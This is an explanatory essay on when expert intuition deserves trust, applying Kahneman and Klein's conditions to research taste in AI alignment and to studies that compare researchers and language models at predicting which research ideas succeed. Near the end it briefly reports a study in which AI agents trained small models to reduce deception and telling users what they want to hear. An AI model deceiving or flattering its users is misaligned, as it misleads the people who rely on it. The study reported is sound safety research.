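# Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition, applied to research taste and AI forecasting

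## What Kahneman and Klein concluded about expert intuition

Expert intuition is an experienced person's ability to reach a good judgment quickly, without working through the reasons for it. Psychologists long disagreed about how far to rely on it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposite sides of that disagreement, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they jointly argued that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the expert works in a regular environment and has had a real chance to learn its regularities. The question of when to trust intuition has since come up for senior researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), who rely on a sense of which projects are worth doing, and for experts who make predictions about AI. Some writers on these subjects cite the 2009 paper, and others reason similarly about feedback without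 citing it.

### The fire ground and the obstacle field

Klein belongs to a school of research, naturalistic decision making, that studies experienced people at their work. In one of its founding studies, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' service, about difficult incidents they had handled. From the accounts they reconstructed 156 points at which the officer could have done something else. They had expected the officers to compare two options, but they found signs of any such comparison in fewer than 12% of the cases. In more than 80%, the officer saw the situation as a typical one and knew the typical response, usually in under a minute. Many officers did not feel that they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves.

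When the usual response did not quite fit, the officer imagined carrying it out. One commander arrived at a highway overpass to find a semi-conscious woman dangling from the supports of a sign. He pictured his crew strapping her into the standard harness, realised that turning her over would endanger everyone, and dropped the idea. He imagined using a second piece of equipment and rejected that too, then settled on a ladder belt, which his crew could fasten from behind. This took less than a minute. The belt turned out to be too big, and the woman slid through it into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better.

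Klein and colleagues set out to learn how officers decide, not whether they decide correctly, and they found errors of judgment in some of the incidents. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can act on a single option, but much weaker evidence that the option is the right one.

Kahneman's school, heuristics and biases, studies mental shortcuts and the errors they produce, and often points to simple statistical rules that outperform experts. A formative experience for Kahneman was helping to assess candidates for officer training during his national service in the Israeli army. Groups of eight strangers had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. Some men took charge, some sulked, and some gave up. The assessors felt that they were seeing each man's true nature, and graded him accordingly. Every few months they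 compared their grades with the opinions of the commanders at the training school. Kahneman (2011) recalls in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* that the forecasts were better than blind guesses, but not by much. The assessors still felt just as sure about the next day's candidates, and Kahneman named this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity.

### Recognition, and what it requires

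Kahneman and Klein could accept each other's evidence, since some professionals can have skilled intuitions while others have merely strong ones. To explain where skilled intuition comes from, they used the account of Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters with William Chase. Chase and Simon estimated that a master remembers 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, so that seeing a position brings a good move to mind before any calculation starts. Simon described intuition in general as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. The same process lets people hear that a friend on the telephone is tired.

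The two conditions follow from this account because people can recognise only cues that are present and that they have learned. The situation must therefore contain valid cues, signs that reliably go with what is coming, and the judge must have met those cues many times and learned what followed. For Kahneman and Klein, this takes prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal." Without that opportunity, a person's intuition can be correct only by luck.

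Experts can have skilled intuition without being able to name the cues they use. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of signs from their answers. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital then confirmed them. This is a better case for skilled intuition than the fire study because the blood tests independently showed whether the nurses were right.

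Kahneman and Klein use "validity" to describe an environment, not a person. An environment has high validity when cues that an observer could identify have stable relationships to later events or to the results of possible actions. There are very probably early signs that a burning building is about to collapse or that an infant is about to become visibly ill. A stock's future price is different, because if public information could predict it, traders would already have acted on that information and the current price would reflect it. Kahneman and Klein therefore treat stock-picking as a task of practically zero validity. They treat long-range political forecasting the same way, relying on Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

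Kahneman and Klein concede that the validity of an environment is not always easy to determine. For stocks, the way markets work is a reason to think validity is low. For politics, they infer low validity largely from experts' repeated failures. That inference is less secure, because experts may also fail when the cues that matter exist but nobody has found them yet.

### Uncertain environments and wicked ones

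An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but the cards and the betting bear a stable relation to the odds, so a player who learns to spot favourable bets will do better over time. Kahneman distinguishes such a game from dice by checking whether the same people keep coming out ahead. He once obtained eight years of results for some 25 wealth advisers at an investment firm and correlated their rankings for every pair of years. The 28 correlations averaged 0.01, which meant the firm had been paying bonuses for luck. None of the executives he asked had expected the figure to be zero.

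In some environments, people also learn the wrong lessons from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called these environments wicked. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and they fell ill as he had predicted. He had plenty of practice, but because the results seemed to confirm his hunches every time, more experience would only have made him more confident.

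Later authors often use "wicked" more broadly. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, apply it to feedback that is distorted, ambiguous or merely delayed. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection*, a paper on choosing athletes, wrongly attributes the contrast between kind and wicked environments to Kahneman and Klein. The narrower meaning is more useful because it separates learning something false from failing to learn. A judge whose feedback is late or missing may know that he hasn't learned, whereas the typhoid doctor had good reason to believe his false conclusion.

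### Whether the conditions are enough

Kahneman and Klein call valid cues and the opportunity to learn them necessary conditions for expert intuition. Their conclusions go further, saying that sufficiently talented people will eventually develop skill where the cues are valid and the feedback is good. Their own example of baseball scouts fits poorly with this claim. Citing Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, they report that scouts had ample opportunity to acquire skill at judging players, yet often missed important variables and gave too much weight to things like a player's looks.

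The cues existed, but according to Larrick and Feiler, professional clubs overvalued running speed, compared with patience and power at the plate, until people began to analyse the statistics systematically. They also offer the most likely explanation of the scouts' failure, which is that scouts had a great deal of practice but very little usable feedback. A scout usually sees a prospect as a teenager. By the time anyone knows how good the player is, he has spent years in the minor leagues, and injuries and coaching have affected how he turned out.

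This preserves the conditions but changes how one has to apply them. People can learn from years of service and thousands of cases only if each judgment has a result they can trace back to it. Feedback can also be one-sided. In Larrick and Feiler's example, a manager sees how the people he hired turn out but never learns about the ones he rejected, so he cannot tell whether his favourite signs of promise predict anything. Even with good feedback, people may not learn much if the cases are all easy, since those who repeat familiar work tend to stop improving.

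The mention of talent creates another problem. If a group of experts meets both conditions and still judges badly, a defender can always reply that they were not talented enough, so no observation can count against the claim. It seems safer to rely on Kahneman and Klein's weaker statement. A lack of valid cues or good feedback is a strong reason not to trust an intuition, and having both is a reason to expect skill, though one would still want to see that skill in a record of results.

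### Professions with mixed marks

Well before the 2009 paper James Shanteau had sorted professions by how their experts perform. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two research traditions had reached opposite conclusions partly because they had studied different work. Decision researchers mostly looked at experts who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists looked at people like physicists, whose subject matter holds still. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

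| How experienced practitioners performed | Professions |
|---|---|
| Well | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poorly | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
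| Well at some tasks, poorly at others | nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau explained the difference by properties of the tasks, among them the predictability of outcomes and the availability of feedback.

The pattern in the bottom row matters most for what came later. Kahneman and Klein call it fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some of a profession's tasks and none at others, and they think it is the rule. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but much less good at noticing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and ordinary rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will prosper but be unable to tell whether its stock is underpriced, though both judgments draw on the same knowledge of the firm.

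A profession is therefore too broad a unit for judging expert intuition. Physicists and mathematicians are in the top row, but the research on physicists that Larrick and Feiler describe is about how they reason through physics problems. Experts look for the underlying principle, while novices notice that there is an inclined plane. That skill doesn't show whether a physicist can tell which open question is worth five years of work.

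Kahneman and Klein had different cases of fractionation in mind. Klein thought of experts who run into something new while doing their usual job. His fire study includes a blaze at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain. Local officers had never dealt with anything like it. They discussed many of the decisions in groups, some for hours, and eventually called in consultants. Kahneman thought of people who apply their knowledge to a different purpose without noticing the change. An intelligence analyst may grow confident from ample feedback on short-term judgments, while the feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous." Kahneman's case is more worrying because nothing in the experts' situation warns them to slow down.

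### Why confidence is a poor guide

An expert who has crossed such a boundary usually feels no different. Skilled and unskilled intuitions both come from memory automatically, and Kahneman and Klein hold that people can't tell them apart by how they feel. Confidence depends mostly on how well the available information fits together. A few weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another will make a coherent story, and the person telling it will feel sure of it, as happened at the wall.

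Knowing a subject well does not prevent overconfidence. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which information technology experts and undergraduates answered numerical questions about the experts' field, giving a range they were 90% sure contained each answer. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and both groups' ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. People in some professions, however, judge their certainty accurately. In one study, when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Meteorologists forecast daily and learn the outcome within a day or so. An outsider has reason to trust their confidence because of this regular feedback, not because they sound sure.

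Researchers in Klein's tradition commonly identify experts by asking their colleagues. In their 2009 paper, Kahneman and Klein accept this method only where there is evidence that the consensus reflects objective success. For fire captains, that evidence can be how much of the building survived. Without such evidence, people with the same training may share the same mistakes and sincerely reassure one another that they are right.

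### Authority and argument

Kahneman and Klein asked when to accept a judgment because of who made it. Their conditions don't apply to an argument that the listener can check. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, and about half the students at some leading American universities gave that answer. Anyone can refute it by adding up the prices, and it doesn't matter who does the addition. Similarly, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns in chess that other grandmasters could not find, but those grandmasters could recognise that the ideas were sound once someone had explained them.

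So an intuition can be the source of a claim without being the grounds for believing it. In *Strategic decisions*, a joint interview in McKinsey Quarterly, even Klein, who defends expert instinct, said that a gut feeling is important data but that nobody should act on it without deliberately evaluating it. Kahneman replied that people have to follow their intuition under time pressure, though he trusted it less than Klein did when a problem was close to unique.

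Few arguments outside mathematics can be checked at every step. A person may set out their reasoning explicitly but base one step on their experience that projects of this sort tend to fail. A listener who cannot test that step has to take it on authority, so Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply fully to it.

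## Which parts of research taste meet the conditions

Researchers often credit their experienced colleagues with "research taste", a sense of which ideas will work out. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, defines it broadly in a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, as the intuitions and judgment that guide any open-ended research decision. Choosing a problem is the most visible part, but taste also helps a researcher decide whether an odd result deserves a closer look, or whether an experiment will distinguish between two hypotheses.

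Some research taste is explicit knowledge. A researcher who understands how a language model works may be able to explain why an experiment will fail, and colleagues can check the explanation. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to the quicker feelings, such as the sense that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too simple. Nanda thinks people acquire these by seeing many research decisions turn out well or badly. He compares the process to training a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and needs many varied examples.

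Nanda divides taste by how soon the results arrive. Tactical taste guides decisions like how to design an experiment or read a plot, where feedback takes minutes to days. Strategic taste guides the choice of a problem or a research direction, where feedback can take months or years. He expects people to improve much faster at tactical taste, and he warns that researchers usually become sure of their intuitions well before the intuitions are correct. He doesn't cite Kahneman and Klein, but he reasons about feedback and confidence as they do.

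Nanda disagrees with Kahneman and Klein about how far skill carries over from one task to another. He defines taste broadly because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general ability, so improving at one part of research often helps with the others. Kahneman and Klein expect expertise to be fractionated, meaning that people can be expert at some tasks in their field but not at others. The disagreement matters a lot for senior researchers, who may have designed hundreds of experiments but chosen only a handful of directions. Both views could be partly right. Someone who has run many experiments probably knows which projects a small team can finish, but that doesn't tell them which finished projects will matter.

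### Craftsmen and mutual admirers

Other people in the field have applied the 2009 result by name. The LessWrong thread *a few thought on the inner ring* discusses a C. S. Lewis essay about the desire to belong to an in-group. One commenter asked how to tell such a group from a circle of sound craftsmen, since the members of both respect one another and every inner circle presumably thinks it selects for competence. Another suggested using the agreement between Kahneman and Klein, summarising it as the view that expert intuitions can be trusted "if & only if the domain has good feedback loops." Without such feedback, the supposed craftsmen might only be admiring one another. Someone replied that the implications for their own line of work were "disturbing".

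The summary leaves out the condition that the environment be regular. Kahneman includes it in the passage of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the blog post *If the environment is sufficiently regular* (2013) quotes, and Klein includes it in *Conversations With Kahneman*. A roulette player gets immediate, clear feedback on every bet but can't learn anything from it, because the outcomes have no pattern.

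The omission affects what to expect from faster feedback in research. Faster feedback would improve strategic taste if promising directions share early signs that a person could learn to notice. But if success depends mostly on discoveries nobody could have anticipated, researchers would only learn sooner how often they guess wrong. Nobody knows how regular alignment research is in this sense, and this may vary between kinds of project.

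### The sceptical argument

People need many clear results to develop skilled intuition. Strategic choices in research produce few results, and those results come late and are hard to interpret. So even if there are signs of which directions will succeed, seniority alone doesn't justify trusting a researcher's strategic taste.

*Research Taste Exercises* (2021), informal notes for researchers by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, supports the first premise. Testing an idea often takes months, Olah writes, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. That feedback is also ambiguous, because a project can fail through a bad idea, poor execution or bad luck.

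Alignment researchers also face a serious difficulty in developing good intuitions about how to control far more capable systems, because they cannot yet test those systems. In the comments on a 2021 discussion between the alignment researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one participant argued more broadly that people in almost every field develop good intuitions by grappling with many concrete problems, but that this works less well in alignment because researchers lack signals that they are going in the right direction. That is too sweeping for work on today's models, where a researcher can measure whether a training method reduces a particular kind of misbehaviour.

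Feedback on a choice of research direction can take years. Suppose a team spends years trying to fully explain how neural networks operate, then gives up that aim for safety work that should produce useful results sooner.

The change of plan could reflect urgency as much as disappointment, and the earlier work may have produced tools that the new work needs, so someone who had doubted the original aim could be wrong to feel vindicated. After years of work, the team's members would have one piece of feedback on one strategic choice, and they could reasonably disagree about what to learn from it.

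The second premise needs some qualification, because the number of examples a person needs depends on how clear the cues are. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of them. Nanda similarly argues that a project can teach a researcher much more than whether it succeeded, if the researcher works out why it did or didn't. But people have trouble detecting weak cues, and they apply them inconsistently even when they do detect them. If the signs of a good research direction are weak, a few well-studied projects will probably not be enough.

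### How long a track record takes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the pace of results matters. Suppose a researcher without taste picks successful projects 50% of the time, and one with good taste does so 60% of the time. A test that wrongly credits the first with skill at most 5% of the time, and recognises the second's skill 80% of the time, needs the results of roughly 150 choices. Over that many choices, the researcher without taste averages 75 successes and seldom gets more than about 85, while the one with taste averages 90.

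At three experiments a week, 150 results take about a year. At two projects a year, they take 75 years.

A more skilled researcher, whose projects succeeded 80% of the time, would need only about 16 projects to show it, which is eight years' work at the same pace. A career could therefore be long enough to reveal exceptional strategic taste, but not moderately good taste. This is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every project clearly succeeds or fails and that the results are independent. In practice, a researcher's projects often rest on a shared assumption, and they may all fail if it is wrong.

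The calculation is about how long it takes to demonstrate a skill, which may be longer than it takes to acquire it. A senior researcher who has completed ten projects could have excellent taste, but neither they nor anyone deciding whether to follow their advice could distinguish it from luck based on that record.

### When quick results mislead

On these figures tactical taste looks fairly safe, since experimenters can collect hundreds of results. But an early study by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, published in 1971, is a reason for caution. In 1969 they asked methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various realistic experiments. According to Kahneman and Klein, these experts followed their intuitions and chose badly, failing to apply rules they certainly knew. Tversky and Kahneman strongly recommended that researchers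 calculate the number instead.

The participants had training and experience, and many had presumably seen plenty of experiments through to the end. The most likely reason this didn't help is that an experiment's result rarely shows that the experiment was too small. If a small study finds an effect, the researcher accepts it. If it finds nothing, he may conclude that there was nothing to find. He would discover the mistake only by repeating the study with a larger sample, and by then he has usually moved on to other work. An AI researcher who compares two training methods by running each once takes a similar risk, because random differences between runs can decide which method looks better.

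So feedback has to be about the decision in question, however quickly it comes. Debugging does well by this standard, because a programmer who misjudges the cause of a crash will usually see the program crash again. Reading a plot does less well, because a researcher can form an impression in seconds but learns whether it was right only if someone runs another experiment to check. The 1971 study shows that a person can do a tactical task for years without learning to do it well. It tested only one of the many decisions that go into an experiment, so it doesn't show that its participants were poor experimenters in general.

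### Borrowed experience

The main reply to the sceptic is that researchers can learn from more than their own projects. Kahneman and Klein say that fire commanders learned from the fires they imagined and discussed over the years, as well as those they fought. Nanda thinks a good mentor is perhaps what speeds up learning most. He suggests that students predict what their mentor will say before asking for advice and, when the answer surprises them, restate the mentor's reasoning until both agree that the student has understood it. Researchers can also practise on papers by guessing the methods and results before looking, though Nanda warns that published work is a biased sample and often flawed.

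Several of Olah's exercises give researchers more feedback, though it is rougher. In one, a researcher writes a list of ideas, asks a respected mentor to score each from 1 to 10, and discusses the disagreements. A mentor can score many ideas in an afternoon, whereas testing a single one might take months. Another exercise uses the many ideas that researchers have but can't pursue themselves. When someone else tries one, the researcher can compare the outcome with what they expected.

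This second exercise is a better answer to the sceptic because the feedback comes from an actual attempt. A researcher who will finish only two projects this year could write down forecasts for 150 projects that other people are starting. The results would arrive just as slowly and be no easier to interpret, and the failures might never be published, but there would be enough results to learn from.

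A mentor's score is a different sort of evidence because it is itself a product of taste. If the mentor has had little usable feedback on strategic choices, a student who learns to predict the scores perfectly will have learned the mentor's opinions, including the mistaken ones. Mentoring can transmit real skill. Researchers turned the infection cues they had collected from neonatal nurses into a training programme for new nurses, and Kahneman and Klein report that it spread widely through the profession. But blood tests could show whether a nurse had been right about an infant, whereas no comparable test can show whether a mentor was right to call a research direction a dead end, especially if the student then abandons it.

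Christian Szegedy, in a comment Olah includes, says he made most of his research errors when he listened to criticism from respected mentors, and that people initially dismissed most of his best work as useless or uninteresting. Olah sees much truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we hear more from people whose unpopular ideas succeeded than from those who ignored good advice and got nowhere. Szegedy's experience shows that respected people can be wrong about ideas, but not how often they are.

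### What agreement among researchers is worth

Agreement among senior researchers may not make up for the weakness of each one's record, because they may all have learned from the same few people and their preferences can influence the results. Once prominent researchers favour a direction, students choose it and funders pay for it. A hundred capable people working for several years will get something publishable out of most topics, and their papers then seem to confirm the original judgment. A neglected direction produces little, so it seems to have deserved neglect. To the extent that this happens, research is a wicked environment, one that teaches false lessons, and senior researchers resemble the doctor who infected patients with typhoid while checking his predictions that they would develop it.

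One LessWrong commenter feared something similar in alignment. People might come to consider research good because high-status researchers approve of it, and researchers might then gain status by producing the kind of work they approve of. Another commenter replied that prestige for useful progress is essentially what gets the work done, but granted that prestige and merit probably don't match exactly. Neither had measured the mismatch, so the worry is plausible but not established.

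People can also leave a field because they disagree with it. A participant in *a few thought on the inner ring* mentioned reports that some AI researchers had started working on human-level AI after reading arguments about AI safety. They accepted that such systems were possible and important, but not that aligning them was extremely difficult. If doubters leave, those who remain will agree with one another more, even if nobody has learned anything.

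Kahneman and Klein require that a consensus about who is an expert reflect objective success, and firefighters can meet this requirement. For alignment researchers to meet it, their colleagues would need to be able to tell whether choosing one research direction over another made an AI system safer. They can sometimes do this for work on existing models but mostly cannot for work on future systems, so even strong agreement about which proposals are best gives an outsider little evidence about whether those proposals will work.

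A partial remedy from Olah's exercises is for researchers to ask where their own community's taste has been wrong in the last few years, and to try to state the strongest version of a neighbouring school's view when its taste differs from theirs. This can expose an assumption the whole group shares, but only later results can show which school was right.

### Getting more out of each project

Researchers can make sure they learn something from a two-year project, even though they can't make it finish sooner. Nanda recommends writing down predictions, and why the idea seems good, before starting work on it. Afterwards the researcher reviews what happened and asks whether success or failure came from luck, execution or the original judgment. Without a written record, it's easy to remember having expected whatever happened. Preetum Nakkiran, another researcher Olah quotes, writes a few pages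 before committing more than a month to a project, explaining why the question matters and what he expects to find.

A prediction is more useful if part of it can be proved wrong early. Someone who expects a method to make future models safer could also predict an effect on a small model that should be visible by the spring. Nanda advises beginners in particular to prefer projects with such intermediate results. But the most important problems may not offer any, and if everyone in a field followed this advice, the field would drift towards questions that are easy to score.

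Klein's premortem is designed for use before a team commits to a plan. The members describe the plan and then imagine that it has ended in disaster. Each spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and a facilitator collects them one person at a time, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein both endorse the method. It relies on a finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, and it lets them voice doubts that organisations tend to suppress once a major plan is under way. The reasons are only opinions at that point, but if the team later compares them with what goes wrong, its members can learn whose doubts were worth listening to.

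## How researchers' judgments of ideas fare when tested

Written predictions can test one researcher's taste, but they take years to accumulate. Some recent studies avoided this wait by asking many researchers to judge the same ideas. One measured how often safety researchers agreed with one another, and others compared researchers' judgments with experimental results.

### Agreement among safety researchers

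Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. The paper starts from a difficulty similar to Kahneman and Klein's, though it doesn't cite them. Much safety research produces no result that would show whose judgment was right. An AI model wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Each proposal went to four researchers, who had about six minutes to score it, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then check one researcher's preference between two proposals against the scores of the other pair, who had taken no part in that researcher's discussion.

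The others shared the preference 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% after, where chance would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussions, compared with 59% for those held with strong confidence beforehand. The 68% is a rough estimate because it comes from about 60 comparisons, around half of them from one researcher.

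Low agreement limits how accurate the researchers can have been. If one of two proposals really is better, two people who disagree about them can't both be right. Researchers who agree 53% of the time can be right at most 76.5% of the time on average, or about 62% if their mistakes are independent.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23% of them, the researchers expected different results, for instance when a technique was applied to new cases. In 21%, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work.

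Experiments could in principle settle the first kind of disagreement, and careful reading would remove the misreadings. But no experiment can show how to weigh novelty against importance. Two researchers with excellent feedback on their past projects might still rank the same proposals differently because they want different things from research.

### What "77% accuracy" means

Baig and colleagues used the scores to build a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, from 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, they treated as correct the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They then drew scores for both proposals from people who hadn't discussed them with that researcher. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which they call the accuracy of expert researchers. On the 50 pairs where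 another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83%.

Both figures measure agreement. Six researchers supplied all 92 "correct" answers, and one of them supplied 38. If the group shares a mistaken belief about which projects make AI safer, that belief raises its measured accuracy and lowers the score of anyone who recognises the mistake. The selection also favours agreement, because people are less likely to dispute a large difference in quality than a small one.

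The ten researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, so their scores are weak evidence about the field's most senior people, who might agree more because they have finished more projects, or less because they have spent their careers on rival approaches.

The authors also tested their own taste. They picked their two favourites from 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in the first round of project selection for a research fellowship, without revealing that AI had written them. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last, though all 40 AI-written proposals may have been weak.

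AI models matched the benchmark's answers less often than the researchers did. Claude Fable 5 was the best of 19 models at 60%, and the rest scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* asked whether the comparison was fair, since the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments and the models couldn't. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which they had been instructed to ignore. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question. The low scores show that models and researchers often chose different proposals, but not whose choices were better.

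Strong confidence helped identify preferences that other researchers shared, but confidence can be a poor guide to whether a judgment is right. At one planning workshop, three junior alignment researchers tried to solve levels of a puzzle game by writing a complete plan before making a move. Each built a plan on an assumption they thought was about 70% likely to be true, and the assumption turned out to be false. Each then made the same mistake twice more, though one lowered his estimate to 60% after his earlier failures.

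If 70% had been a fair estimate, nine failures in nine attempts would have been very unlikely. But this is an anecdote about three people playing a game full of false leads, and a later group that included more experienced researchers did better. The participants had also reasoned that the level would be impossible unless their assumption held, so their confidence may have come from needing a plan rather than from recognition.

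### Picking the idea that works

For some ideas, an experiment can show whose judgment was right. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from published AI papers. They tested whether a language model and human experts could read descriptions of both methods and predict which had performed better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and gave it a tool for searching older papers. They also recruited 25 language-model researchers, five for each of five topics, and tested them on 45 pairs from their own topics.

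The experts' majority vote picked the better idea in 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained model did so in 29 (64.4%). Even the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, reached 60%.

Seven pairs is a small margin, and the experts spent an average of only nine minutes on each pair. They might also do better on typical cases, since Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult set. The evidence for the model is much stronger than the evidence against the experts, because the model was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. At least one idea in every pair was newer than anything in the original GPT-4.1's training data.

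The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce. Each matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, but everyone's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would match theirs about 69% of the time. The experiments therefore did not overturn a confident consensus, and the experts seem mostly to have been guessing on these pairs.

These experts did share at least one misleading cue, mathematical complexity. Wen and colleagues found that the experts often favored the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it was the worse one. Complexity may mislead researchers in the way a player's looks misled baseball scouts.

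A much smaller model can learn the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained one on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods. It picked the idea with the better benchmark result 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5, a far larger model without this training. The ideas in their main test came from the same years as the training ideas, so the test is a weaker test of foresight than Wen and colleagues' test on newer work.

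Researchers' opinions of an idea can also change after someone carries it out. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked language researchers to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written them, and the AI ideas received higher ratings. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the three compared ratings from before and after people carried out the ideas. The AI ideas' lead narrowed, as Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *IdeaTaste*, apparently because the descriptions had made them look better, relative to the human ideas, than they proved to be. The later ratings are still opinions, but the reviewers had more information because they were judging finished projects.

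### Rules and weak cues

A simple statistical rule can predict better than an expert. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by statistical rules, on outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The rules used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues, which covered 136 such studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rule did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

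Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that experts are inept. In their view, people normally find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback. The tasks in these studies were noisy or complicated, and the rules also failed often, though less often than the experts. When cues are weak, a statistical analysis is more likely than a person to detect them, and it applies them the same way every time.

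In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated their diagnoses, then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Since each formula contained no knowledge that its clinician lacked, Kahneman and Klein conclude that inconsistency must have seriously reduced the clinicians' accuracy.

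The results from idea comparison fit the first half of this explanation fairly well. Before training on past results, GPT-4.1 did little better than guessing, even with the search tool. After training on thousands of examples with clear answers, it did much better, as one would expect if descriptions of research ideas contain weak signs of success that can be learned only from a very large number of cases.

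It is harder to credit consistency for the models' performance. In Baig and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points, and the models most sensitive to order tended to score lower. Wen and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as wrong, so their system had to be consistent to succeed. But a language model that hasn't been trained for the task isn't reliably consistent in the way a formula is.

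The experts may also have failed because they lacked practice, even if the cues are fairly strong. Few researchers have predicted thousands of benchmark results and learned the answers immediately. One could test this explanation by giving a group of researchers several hundred past pairs, showing them the result after each, and seeing whether they improve. Goldberg's method would test the other possibility, that their judgments are inconsistent. If a simple formula that imitates a researcher's choices predicts results better than the researcher does, inconsistency is part of the problem.

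### From benchmarks to research directions

Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that the conditions for building a good rule are demanding. Its designers need a list of variables they trust, a reliable measure of success, and many similar cases. The rule must also be worth its cost and unlikely to go out of date. Benchmark contests provide a clear measure and plenty of cases, but a rule could well go out of date in a field that changes so fast. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an older model whose knowledge ended in 2021, on the same examples, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 53.7%. They suspect this was partly because its knowledge was outdated and partly because its reasoning was weaker.

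There are few comparable cases and no agreed measure of success for choices of research direction. A model that predicts which of two methods will score higher has learned something close to tactical taste, but the task doesn't require judging whether the score is worth raising.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its scores and tried again, for up to two days. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems.

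The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea improved every benchmark without damaging the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was lopsided. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The comparison is more informative about the value of feedback than about whose taste is better. The agents had the rapid, clear results that Kahneman and Klein call for, and the researchers had to rely on what they already knew.

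Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas gave no advantage. But the agents could drop an idea after giving it a fair try, and a poor starting point wastes little time when another attempt takes under an hour. Someone choosing a two-year project can't correct a mistake as quickly.

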